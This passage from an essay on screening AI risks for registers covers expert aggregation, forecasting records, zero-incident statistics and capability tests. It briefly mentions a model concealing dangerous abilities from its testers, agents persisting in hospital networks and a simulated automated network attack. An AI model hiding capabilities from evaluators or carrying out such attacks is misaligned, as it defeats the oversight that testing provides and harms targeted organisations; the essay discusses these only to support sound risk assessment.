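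Cooke's method suits estimation and can be used for the future as well as the present. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, researchers tested experts on past price changes before using their forecasts of later ones. A hospital could test its experts on last year's attempted break-ins. But calibration questions can't show which experts are good at thinking of risks that nobody has listed.

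### Ten experts and a 1% threshold

However carefully the organisers question the experts, they still have to combine the answers. Suppose the hospital lists only risks with a chance of at least 1%, and it asks ten experts how likely AI agents are to force it to close for a week this year. Eight experts say 0.1%, one says 5% and one says 20%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
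| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle | 0.1% | Leave out |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten answers and take the tenth root | About 0.25% | Leave out |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten answers and divide by ten | About 2.6% | Include |

The arithmetic mean of the ten answers is about 26 times the median. If the hospital had not chosen a rule in advance, whoever did the calculation could decide whether to list the risk.

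The median does not reflect how worried the minority is. It would still be 0.1% if the last two experts had both said 90%. This protects the result from careless or attention-seeking answers, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using the median to summarise first estimates for that reason.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny answers. If one of the eight experts had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall by more than half, even though both figures mean "very unlikely" to most people. If anyone said zero, the result would be zero, so a single expert could veto any risk.

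The arithmetic mean makes sense if the hospital thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right about the risk. There is then a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 20%, which alone adds two percentage points to the mean. But one expert can force a risk onto the list. With a 1% threshold, any single estimate above 10% is enough, whatever the other nine experts say.

For screening, the arithmetic mean is the best of the three, because wrongly dropping a risk is usually harder to notice and correct than wrongly keeping one. The expert who said 20% may also be the only one who has tried to break into the hospital's network, and so may know more about the risk than the others.

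A median or a performance-weighted average is easier to defend in final scoring. By then the assessors have examined the minority's reasons, and the scores decide how to divide a budget, so if one pessimist inflates a score, another entry loses money.

The hospital could also screen without averaging. It might carry forward any risk that at least a fifth of the panel puts above the threshold, and any risk for which a single expert describes a specific route to harm that the others can't rebut. Under this rule, nobody gains by exaggerating a number. Our ten experts would carry the closure forward, because two of them put it above 1%.

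Before applying any rule, the hospital should check that everyone answered the same question. The expert who said 20% may have meant the chance that some hospital in the country would close. If both dissenters had misread the question this way and corrected their answers to 0.1%, every method would rightly leave the risk out.

### What the World Economic Forum's ranking measures

Many boards will encounter expert opinion as a published ranking. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks using a survey from August and September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses from its network and used 1,302. Business people made up 38% of the respondents, academics 24%, people from civil society 13%, and people from governments and international organisations 10% each. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America.

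The Forum chose the 33 risks itself. Respondents could suggest others, but the ranking covers only those 33. Respondents rated the likely impact of each listed risk on a scale from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Respondents also chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth. The one-year and two-year rankings come from different questions. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI for 2026, which was enough for eighth place. The two-year ranking averages everyone's scores, so a small group of very worried people has little effect on it.

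The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI risks either as still distant or as part of other risks. In the two-year ranking, misinformation came second and cyber insecurity sixth. If a respondent counts AI-made fakes as misinformation and AI-assisted attacks as cyber insecurity, much less remains to count under AI. AI's low rank may therefore be partly due to how the Forum divided its list.

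The ranking measures how severe one network of leaders expects each risk to be, compared with 32 others. It doesn't include probabilities, so an assessor can't use it to decide whether a risk is above a 1% threshold. Ranking 30th would not be a good reason to leave AI off a two-year register either, because every risk on the list had already passed the Forum's own screening. The ranking is more useful for finding gaps, since a board could go through all 33 risks and ask why any of them is missing from its own register.

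### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk to estimate the probability of different levels of harm across the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

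These were the five most severe risks if governments and organisations take no extra measures:

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that the order of the five means almost nothing. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks, including these five, at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

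These results would not help an assessor shorten a list, because a 5% cutoff would keep every risk, even with precautions. One reason may be that the definition of catastrophe combines very different harms. A million deaths is equivalent to $100 billion only if each death is valued at $100,000, and several years of ordinary fraud could reach $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. An assessor should therefore not copy the 21.5% into a register as the chance of a million deaths.

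The scale can also exclude a risk. The experts had to rate harm to AI systems themselves on a scale whose ten kinds of harm did not include it. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to treat its low rating as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

Every respondent, whatever their field, was asked to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth on this measure but 20th on severity. An organisation that listed only the top ten risks could therefore include or omit overreliance, depending on which question it asked experts.

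### How accurate experts have been about AI

The best evidence about experts' accuracy comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys. In 2022 it collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in particular fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

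| What AI systems achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median prediction was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

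The Institute's current panel has made a similar mistake about AI. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump is less dramatic than it looks because the set has only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article, so the model had solved five. But it still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

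People can learn from such errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters also underestimated progress. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating it.

Experts who misjudge what AI models can do may also misjudge the risk of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the team after 2030, but the researchers' tests showed that existing models already did.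 An assessor who used the 0.3% estimate and a 1% threshold for listing would have left the risk out, partly because of the experts' outdated belief about the models. It is safer to ask experts how likely the harm is if a model has a given ability, and to have somebody else test whether models have it.

However, experts have also overestimated how much AI models help people. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results. Most expected the models to be more useful than they were.

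For a model with a high test score to cause harm, somebody also has to try to misuse it, make it work outside a test, and get past any defences. Experts who underestimate test scores may overestimate how likely these later steps are, so their record does not justify raising every estimate of harm. But it is a reason to distrust any decision to leave out a risk because models are expected to lack some ability for several more years.

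The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy can't settle who is right about disasters. This would make Cooke's method hard to use for AI catastrophes. Organisers could easily write calibration questions about next year's test scores, but the resulting weights might favour people with no special insight into catastrophes.

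The tournament gives some support for using medians, which were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. But assuming that current trends would continue was just as accurate, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that ignores worried minorities will usually look accurate on such questions as long as none of the events happens.

### Choosing the panel

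The choice of experts can matter as much as the method. Saeri and colleagues approached 826 people through direct invitations and referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who are worried about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who study a danger know more about it than others do, but they may have chosen to study it because it seemed alarming.

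An organiser can add people from outside the field and compare the two groups' answers. This won't show which group is right, since the outsiders may be less worried only because they know less. If the groups differ widely, the organiser should at least not report a single combined figure.

Panels also need several kinds of knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that a panel on biological risks include people who can interpret a model's test scores, people who know how biological weapons work, and people who work on defences against them. The hospital's panel would similarly need someone who understands AI agents, someone who knows how criminals attack hospitals, and someone who has kept a ward running without computers.

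Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. A developer's employees may know about unreleased models, but their employer benefits from a short list. Safety researchers and consultants may get more funding or work from a long one. A panel that excluded all of them would lose much of its knowledge. It seems better to let them nominate risks and present evidence, and to have people with less at stake judge whether a risk meets the tests. Organisers should also publish everyone's interests, though disclosure doesn't remove bias.

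Saeri and colleagues disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their study and reviewed its design, but say that it did not influence the data or the analysis. They note that some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in the results. The panellists' answers are anonymous, which lets them disagree with their employers but prevents readers from checking whether a particular company's staff rated its risks lower.

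Anonymity is also the standard remedy for groupthink, since people find it easier to express an unpopular view when nobody knows it is theirs. Hereth and colleagues also gave every shortlisted issue at least two "cynics", who researched it before the workshop. Nobody was assigned their own suggestion. Criticism takes less courage when it is part of someone's job. But only 20 of the 33 participants came to the workshop, and 14 of those were from the humanities and social sciences, so cynics with similar training may all have missed the same technical objection.

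Experts who have all learned from the same sources are not independent, whatever voting procedure is used. AI risk is a small field, and Marta Ziosi and Sean McGregor, whose work on frontier risk management and AI incidents appears in earlier sections, also co-wrote Saeri and colleagues' study. Many of that study's co-authors were also panellists. An assessor who cites all three works in support of an entry has less independent evidence than three citations suggest.

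Language models could make this problem worse. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes using them as panellists, because a panel of models would be cheap enough to consult on many more risks and to repeat whenever threats change. The researchers check the models' estimates against known test results and human experts' answers. Repeating an estimate cheaply would be useful when a new AI model comes out. But copies of one model have all learned from the same text, so an assessor learns very little from their agreement.

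## Risks with little or no track record

Experts often disagree about a new AI risk because nothing like it has happened yet. Some take the lack of incidents as a sign that the risk is small, while others think it is too early to tell. Simple arithmetic can settle part of this disagreement by showing how much evidence a given number of years without an incident provides.

### What four quiet years prove

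OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public has used systems of this kind for about four years. Some possible disasters, such as AI agents closing hospitals across a whole country, have not happened in that time. If such a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. A country facing a yearly probability of 16% would therefore have about a 50% chance of seeing no such disaster in four years.

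Statisticians usually describe what a record rules out with a 95% upper bound. This is the yearly probability at which a record this quiet would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 53%

Four years without an event therefore rule out only the most extreme claims. The record is compatible with any yearly probability from near zero to 53%. The low end of that range is in the bottom likelihood band of Britain's national register, and the high end comes to about 98% over five years, which is in the top band.

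An assessor who wants a single estimate can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an event and one without to the record. If the record is four years with no events, this gives one event in six years, or a 17% chance of an event in the next year. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, in effect adds half a year with an event and half a year without, which gives 10%.

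The two estimates differ because Laplace's rule treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 100%. Before the first year, both put the chance of the disaster at 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about an event without precedent. With only four years of data, the starting assumption determines most of the answer, so a "10%" on a register mostly reflects the assessor's choice of formula.

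The record is especially little help in distinguishing small probabilities from very small ones. The chance of four years without an event is 96% if its yearly probability is 1%, and 99.96% if it is 0.01%. Because these figures are so close, the record gives almost no reason to favor one probability over the other. Yet this hundredfold difference could easily determine whether the risk belongs on the list.

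When an event has never occurred, dividing three by the number of periods observed gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its probability per period. Showing that a risk is below 0.2% per five years, the top of Britain's lowest band, would therefore take about 1,500 event-free five-year periods, or 7,500 years. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight. By the same rule, demonstrating this from experience alone would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for that long before selling it, so engineers have to test its parts and analyse how they might fail together.

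### Why AI breaks the assumption of a constant probability

These calculations assume that next year will be like the last four, but AI systems and the amount people use them have changed too quickly for that assumption to hold.

Growth in use alone can greatly change the estimate. Suppose people used AI agents for one unit of work in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. If the trend continues, they will do 16 units next year, more than the 15 they did in the first four years combined. Laplace's rule, applied to small units of work instead of years, then puts the chance of a disaster next year at about 52%. Neither this figure nor the earlier 17% is a serious forecast, but both come from the same rule and the same disaster-free record, and the estimate tripled because the assessor counted use instead of time.

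Counting tasks also makes the track record look longer than it is. A hospital might report that its agents have completed 50 million tasks without shutting down the network. But if the agents are copies of one model, those tasks are not 50 million independent tests. The copies may all share a flaw that appears only under a condition none of them has met, such as a particular error message from the backup system.

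The probability can also fall as developers add safeguards and hospitals improve their defences. An estimate based on the quiet years would then overstate the current risk. An assessor can't tell from the record alone which way the probability has moved, so any claim that it is roughly constant needs separate evidence.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to count

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the deadliest disasters look rarer than they are, because people can study only a past that their ancestors survived.

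In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets like Earth, each planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some past period, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with geologists, who find traces of an eruption on 50, or 9%. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, about 5.5 times as high.

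In general, if *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with such an event in their past is:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

As survival becomes less likely, this share falls towards zero. If nobody could survive the disaster, no group of geologists would find a record of it, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

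In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival, using estimates of when habitable planets formed. If something regularly destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before much of the destruction, but Earth formed fairly late. They applied this method to particle accelerators and put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below one in a trillion per year.

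Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. In the planet example, a rival to the 50% theory might hold that only 1% of planets have an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets, 550 would still have people under the 50% theory and 991 under the 1% theory, so being alive favours the 1% theory. The geologists then find no eruption, which would happen on 500 of those 550 planets and 990 of those 991. People would therefore be alive and find no eruption on 500 planets in 1,000 under the 50% theory and 990 in 1,000 under the 1% theory. A Martian who had watched Earth from a safe distance would have the same figures. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel and that people can use the historical record much as they would use a series of coin flips.

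Thomas admits that one step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people exist. His main point still seems right to me, or at least to anyone who thinks beliefs should follow the evidence people have rather than the evidence they might have had.

The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes. Even if Thomas is right, four years without a catastrophe are no more informative than four coin flips. Humanity's much longer survival does not help either, because capable AI systems did not exist for nearly all of it. Thomas himself notes that people have little evidence to rely on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. The problem does not arise for smaller disasters, such as the closure of a country's hospitals, because plenty of people would survive to report them.

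### A tiny estimate depends on the argument behind it

When a risk has no track record, an assessor may try to calculate its probability from theory. A result of one in a billion doesn't by itself make the risk safe to leave out because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the calculation could be wrong. The figure is the probability of disaster given that the argument behind it is sound.

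Let *X* be the disaster, *A* a sound argument, and ¬*A* a flawed one. The full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

In their example, the report looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these chances gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, which is a thousand times larger than the report's own estimate of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

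The same thing can happen with much less extreme figures. Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that its payment agent has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of shutting down the network, arguing that the agent has no access to it. The hospital's security team thinks there is a 5% chance that this argument has a flaw, such as a password that two systems share, and a 2% chance of a shutdown if it does. The total chance is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the supplier's figure.

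Flawed arguments are common enough to make this a practical concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to release 4–8 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had left one reaction out of their model.

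Particle physics provides a closer parallel to screening. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. It did contain a flaw of the kind described in the previous section, because it ignored that observers must live on a surviving planet. Nobody had known that the published argument was incomplete until Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out, after the collider had been running for five years. Their correction supported the conclusion that the machine was safe.

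*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a later machine near Geneva, and who spoke of a still more extreme probability of disaster, below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so the figure is mostly an estimate of the risk assuming nobody made a mistake.

One objection to this way of thinking is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true of ordinary estimates, but when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities balance.

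The third objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They accept this, but calculate that even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula's main weakness is that someone has to estimate how likely the disaster is if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part. A supplier can reach the right conclusion through a flawed argument, so a flaw doesn't mean the disaster will happen. The formula therefore gives an assessor a reason to distrust a tiny probability, but seldom a good estimate to replace it.

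A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The hospital might have three reasons to think a shutdown is very unlikely: the agent has no access to the network, the network accepts commands only from two named people, and staff can restart everything within an hour. If each reason has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. But a stolen administrator's password might invalidate the first two at once. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second plays devil's advocate and tries to show that the danger is real, with each team criticising the other's work.

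### The case for listing only risks with evidence

Some assessors respond to all this uncertainty by listing only risks for which they have evidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can give serious attention to only a limited number of risks.
2. Without a past case or an experiment, assessors cannot tell a real risk from an imagined one, or check whether a control works.
3. The probabilities that people offer instead are too unreliable to make up for the missing evidence.
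4. So a register should contain only risks that evidence supports, and the others can wait until some appears.

The safety framework from Cohere (2025), a company that sells AI models to businesses, concentrates on known risks that people can measure or observe. It leaves out autonomous AI and some weapons risks because, Cohere says, research into whether such abilities will arise and cause real harm is still immature. The company presents this as part of its focus on real-world risks and the needs of its business customers.

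Singapore's government technology agency and a university there have produced a milder version for organisations that use AI agents. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) tell assessors to combine each part or ability of an agent with a way it could fail and a harm that could result. Some combinations make no sense, so they suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. A laboratory demonstration is enough, so the hospital could list the danger of hidden instructions in emails before any thief had used them. However, the test depends on what researchers have chosen to study, so a danger that nobody has examined would fail it.

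The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the third premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count car accidents among similar drivers, but there is no group of similar cases for human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI disasters. That leaves personal judgement, which they think looks more rigorous than it is when somebody writes it as a percentage.

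A good forecasting record does not establish that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten rare disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. The first forecaster's estimates are 10,000 times higher, but if none of the disasters occurs, the two will have nearly identical scores on any ordinary measure, and nobody can tell from the results which of them to believe.

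### The case for listing risks with a credible pathway

Other assessors would list a severe risk as soon as someone can describe a believable way for it to happen:

1. Some harms would be so large or permanent that people could not afford to learn from the first case.
2. A short, quiet record is very weak evidence that such a harm is unlikely.
3. People can often trace a credible route to the harm before it happens, and can do something about it.
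4. So a register should include a severe risk once someone has described a credible route.

Most large AI developers reason this way, including OpenAI and Meta with their plausibility tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), these developers use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. They start with a broad kind of catastrophe, narrow it to a specific outcome, and work out how an attacker could use a model to cause it.

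In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It uses those abilities as the thresholds it tests for. Mapping a route is therefore useful even when nobody can say how likely it is, because it identifies the evidence assessors should look for next.

### How each side answers the other

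People who want evidence first can object that almost any route sounds credible if it is told well. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a route has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole route has only a 12% chance. An assessor who finds every step plausible may never notice this. And if a route is enough for inclusion, a person could get anything onto the register by claiming that the harm would be enormous.

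*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the last point. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. The paper concedes that this principle could cause trouble if the probabilities were tiny, but notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This fairly describes many experts' views, though it won't persuade anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of those estimates.

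Advocates of the pathway approach can reply that if the probabilities are unreliable, nobody can show that they are low enough to ignore. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. An assessor who leaves a risk off a register is also making a decision, and is treating the risk as small without having shown that it is.

They can also question whether evidence will arrive in time. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons it might not. AI abilities can improve before anyone has built suitable safeguards, some harms would be irreversible, and a model might conceal a dangerous ability from its testers. Such concealment would remove the evidence that people waiting for test results need.

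Cohere lets customers run its models on their own computers, where it has no access to their data or systems. This protects customers' privacy, but if a model did something dangerous there, Cohere might learn of it only if the customer noticed and reported it.

People who want evidence first still have a good reply. Each entry takes resources to address, and there are far more conceivable routes to harm than anyone could prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is that an unreliable probability might also lead a government to adopt drastic measures against a danger that turns out not to exist.

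I think the decision to list a risk with little or no track record should depend mostly on whether the organisation could withstand the first case. A hospital can wait for evidence that its agent pays invoices twice, because one duplicate payment costs it little. It wouldn't be sensible for a government to wait for agents to close every hospital in the country, so a credible pathway should be enough to list that kind of risk.

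After adding such a risk to its register, the government can still require strong evidence before it takes drastic measures or spends a lot of money. The first version of the entry might only require officials to write down whom to call at each AI company and to rehearse the scenario once a year. Those steps would be worthwhile even if the scenario turned out to be unlikely.

### Pathways, comparisons and precursors as evidence

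When a risk has no track record, assessors can still use several kinds of evidence. A causal pathway is the easiest kind to produce and to misuse. A credible pathway should name the system and the people involved, set out every step, and identify the hardest one. In the example of agents that keep returning to hospital networks, the hardest step might be renting enough computers without anyone noticing. An assessor can then look for evidence about that step instead of arguing about the whole pathway.

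Assessors should not dismiss a risk because one pathway to it is unlikely, since there may be others. If the pathway in the earlier example has about a 12% chance of succeeding and there are ten independent pathways like it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 71%. Nobody knows how many pathways exist for a new kind of AI risk, so assessors should use a pathway to show that something could happen, and be much more cautious about using it to estimate how often.

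Comparisons with older technologies can supply figures, but the figures are useful only if the comparison is a good one. The hospital's payment agent resembles a new clerk, an ordinary accounting program and an outside contractor. Clerks sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, accounting programs don't read emails at all, and contractors may have several clients with conflicting interests. Each comparison would suggest a different level of risk, so an assessor could pick the one that gives the desired answer.

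Comparing single steps is safer than comparing whole technologies. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that starts with a harm people already cause without AI, divides it into steps, and estimates how much AI would change each one. In an invented example, criminals attack a hospital 20 times a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 1.5%, there would be 0.6. Most of such an estimate comes from real records, and anyone who disagrees with it can say which adjustment they would change. The method has produced nine models of cyber risk. It is much less useful for loss of control, for which Ziosi and colleagues note there are no relevant historical data.

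A precursor, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, is an event that resembles an early part of a disaster. It can show that some of the steps in a pathway are possible. Ord and colleagues suggest that precursors can also help test theories that predict rare disasters, because these theories often predict smaller, more common ones too, and people can check whether those occur. For example, if an assessor expects AI agents to cause a national emergency about once a decade and minor break-ins every month, several years without break-ins would be a good reason to revise the theory.

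Inferring safety from the absence of a disaster is less reliable. Twenty minor break-ins without a disaster might mean that the last line of defence is strong, or that no agent has yet tried to get past it. To find out which, the assessor has to test that defence separately, much as the hospital tested its staff with fake requests to change bank details.

### What capability tests add

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out a task, usually in an artificial setting. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

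This is strong evidence that automated network attacks are plausible. Assessors should no longer leave them out on the ground that AI systems get lost in long attacks, which was a reasonable claim before a model had carried one out. They should also recheck any earlier decision that relied on that claim.

The result is much weaker evidence about frequency. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate in the simulation could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the intruder. A real hospital may have such staff, or it may have older software and nobody on duty at night, so the real success rate could be lower or higher. To estimate the risk, an assessor would also need to know how many people will try such an attack and whether the developer's safeguards will stop them. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that a capability test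 measures what a model can do, and that an assessor needs more than that to work out the risk.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it is a very short track record. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that gave 53% for four quiet years. At that rate, an attacker who can try a hundred times would very likely succeed at least once. Testers may also give a model less computing time or worse tools than its later users will have. Small changes in how they word the instructions can also change the result.

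A successful test should count for more than a failed one in deciding whether to include a risk, because one success is enough to show that a step is possible. A failure is a reason to leave out a risk only if the testers made many attempts, gave the model good tools, and tested something close to the version people will use. Even then, it stops being a reason once a better model comes out.

### What a controlled trial adds

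Testing a model alone does not show how much it helps a person. Researchers can measure that with a controlled trial, randomly giving some people access to AI and comparing them with people who do not have it.

Many forecasters failed to predict the results of Active Site's trial, which compared people using language models with people using only the internet. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and their tasks were similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5% of the language model group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

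This trial is better evidence than a high score on a biology exam because the participants had to work with real equipment. It is strong evidence against the claim that the language models available in mid-2025, when the trial took place, could quickly turn beginners into competent virologists. An assessor should not use that claim to justify an entry.

However, the trial is not a good reason to drop biological weapons from a list. Only nine people in the two groups finished the sequence, too few to rule out that the models doubled the chance of success. The participants were beginners, so the result doesn't show how much a model would help someone who already works in a laboratory. Newer models may also help beginners more than those of 2025 did.

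The size of the possible harm also matters. A trial with no clear effect would be a good reason to leave out the risk that an AI system gives poor advice to amateur gardeners. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the same result should affect how a developer describes the risk and which users it worries about most. To remove the entry, a developer would need a larger trial, with current models and more experienced participants.

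## Recording and revisiting the reasons

Suppose a developer removed biological weapons from its list after a larger trial. The decision might be right, but outsiders could check it only if the developer had recorded which models the trial used, who took part and which inclusion test the risk then failed. An ordinary register has no place for these details, so it keeps no record of rejected candidates. Assessors therefore need a separate screening record that covers every candidate they considered, including those they accepted.

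### What a screening record contains

An outsider should be able to read the record, repeat the reasoning and point to the step they dispute. For that, each candidate needs:

- the scenario, saying who does what with which kind of AI system, and whom it harms
- the scope and assumptions, such as the period, the place and the version of the model
- the risks that the assessors grouped it with
- the result of every test, including the ones it passed
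- the evidence for each result, and what kind of evidence it is
- any dissent, with the dissenter's reason
- the decision
- the person responsible for the decision, and its date
- what would reopen it

Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning the scope at the start determines which harms assessors emphasise, whom they consult and how much risk they accept. They also say that assessors must look beyond a system's intended uses to foreseeable misuse, which most organisations do not list systematically. If a hospital records the scope as "paying approved suppliers" and a department later lets the same agent answer patients' letters, anyone reading the record can see that the old exclusions do not cover the new job.

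Assessors should record what kind of evidence they used, because some kinds go out of date sooner than others. The fact that a bank refuses payments above £2,000 holds until the bank changes its limit, while the fact that a model failed a test ten times may no longer apply once the supplier installs a new model. A reviewer who finds only "evidence: strong" cannot tell which kind was used or how soon to recheck it.

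Dissent belongs in the record even if it did not change the decision, because the next reviewer can then check the dissenter's reason.

### Why "not included" is not a reason

Marking a risk "not included" records the outcome but not the reason. If manipulation is missing from a developer's list, perhaps nobody proposed it, or the developer may have thought the harm too small, been unable to measure the risk, or given it to another team. A critic who doesn't know which reason applied could spend a year collecting evidence of severe harm when the developer's objection was that nobody can measure the risk.

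OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not say which criterion it failed to meet. Rules in other fields require more explanation. The US rules for nuclear waste repositories require a technical basis for each exclusion, and FEMA requires counties to explain why they omitted a commonly recognised hazard.

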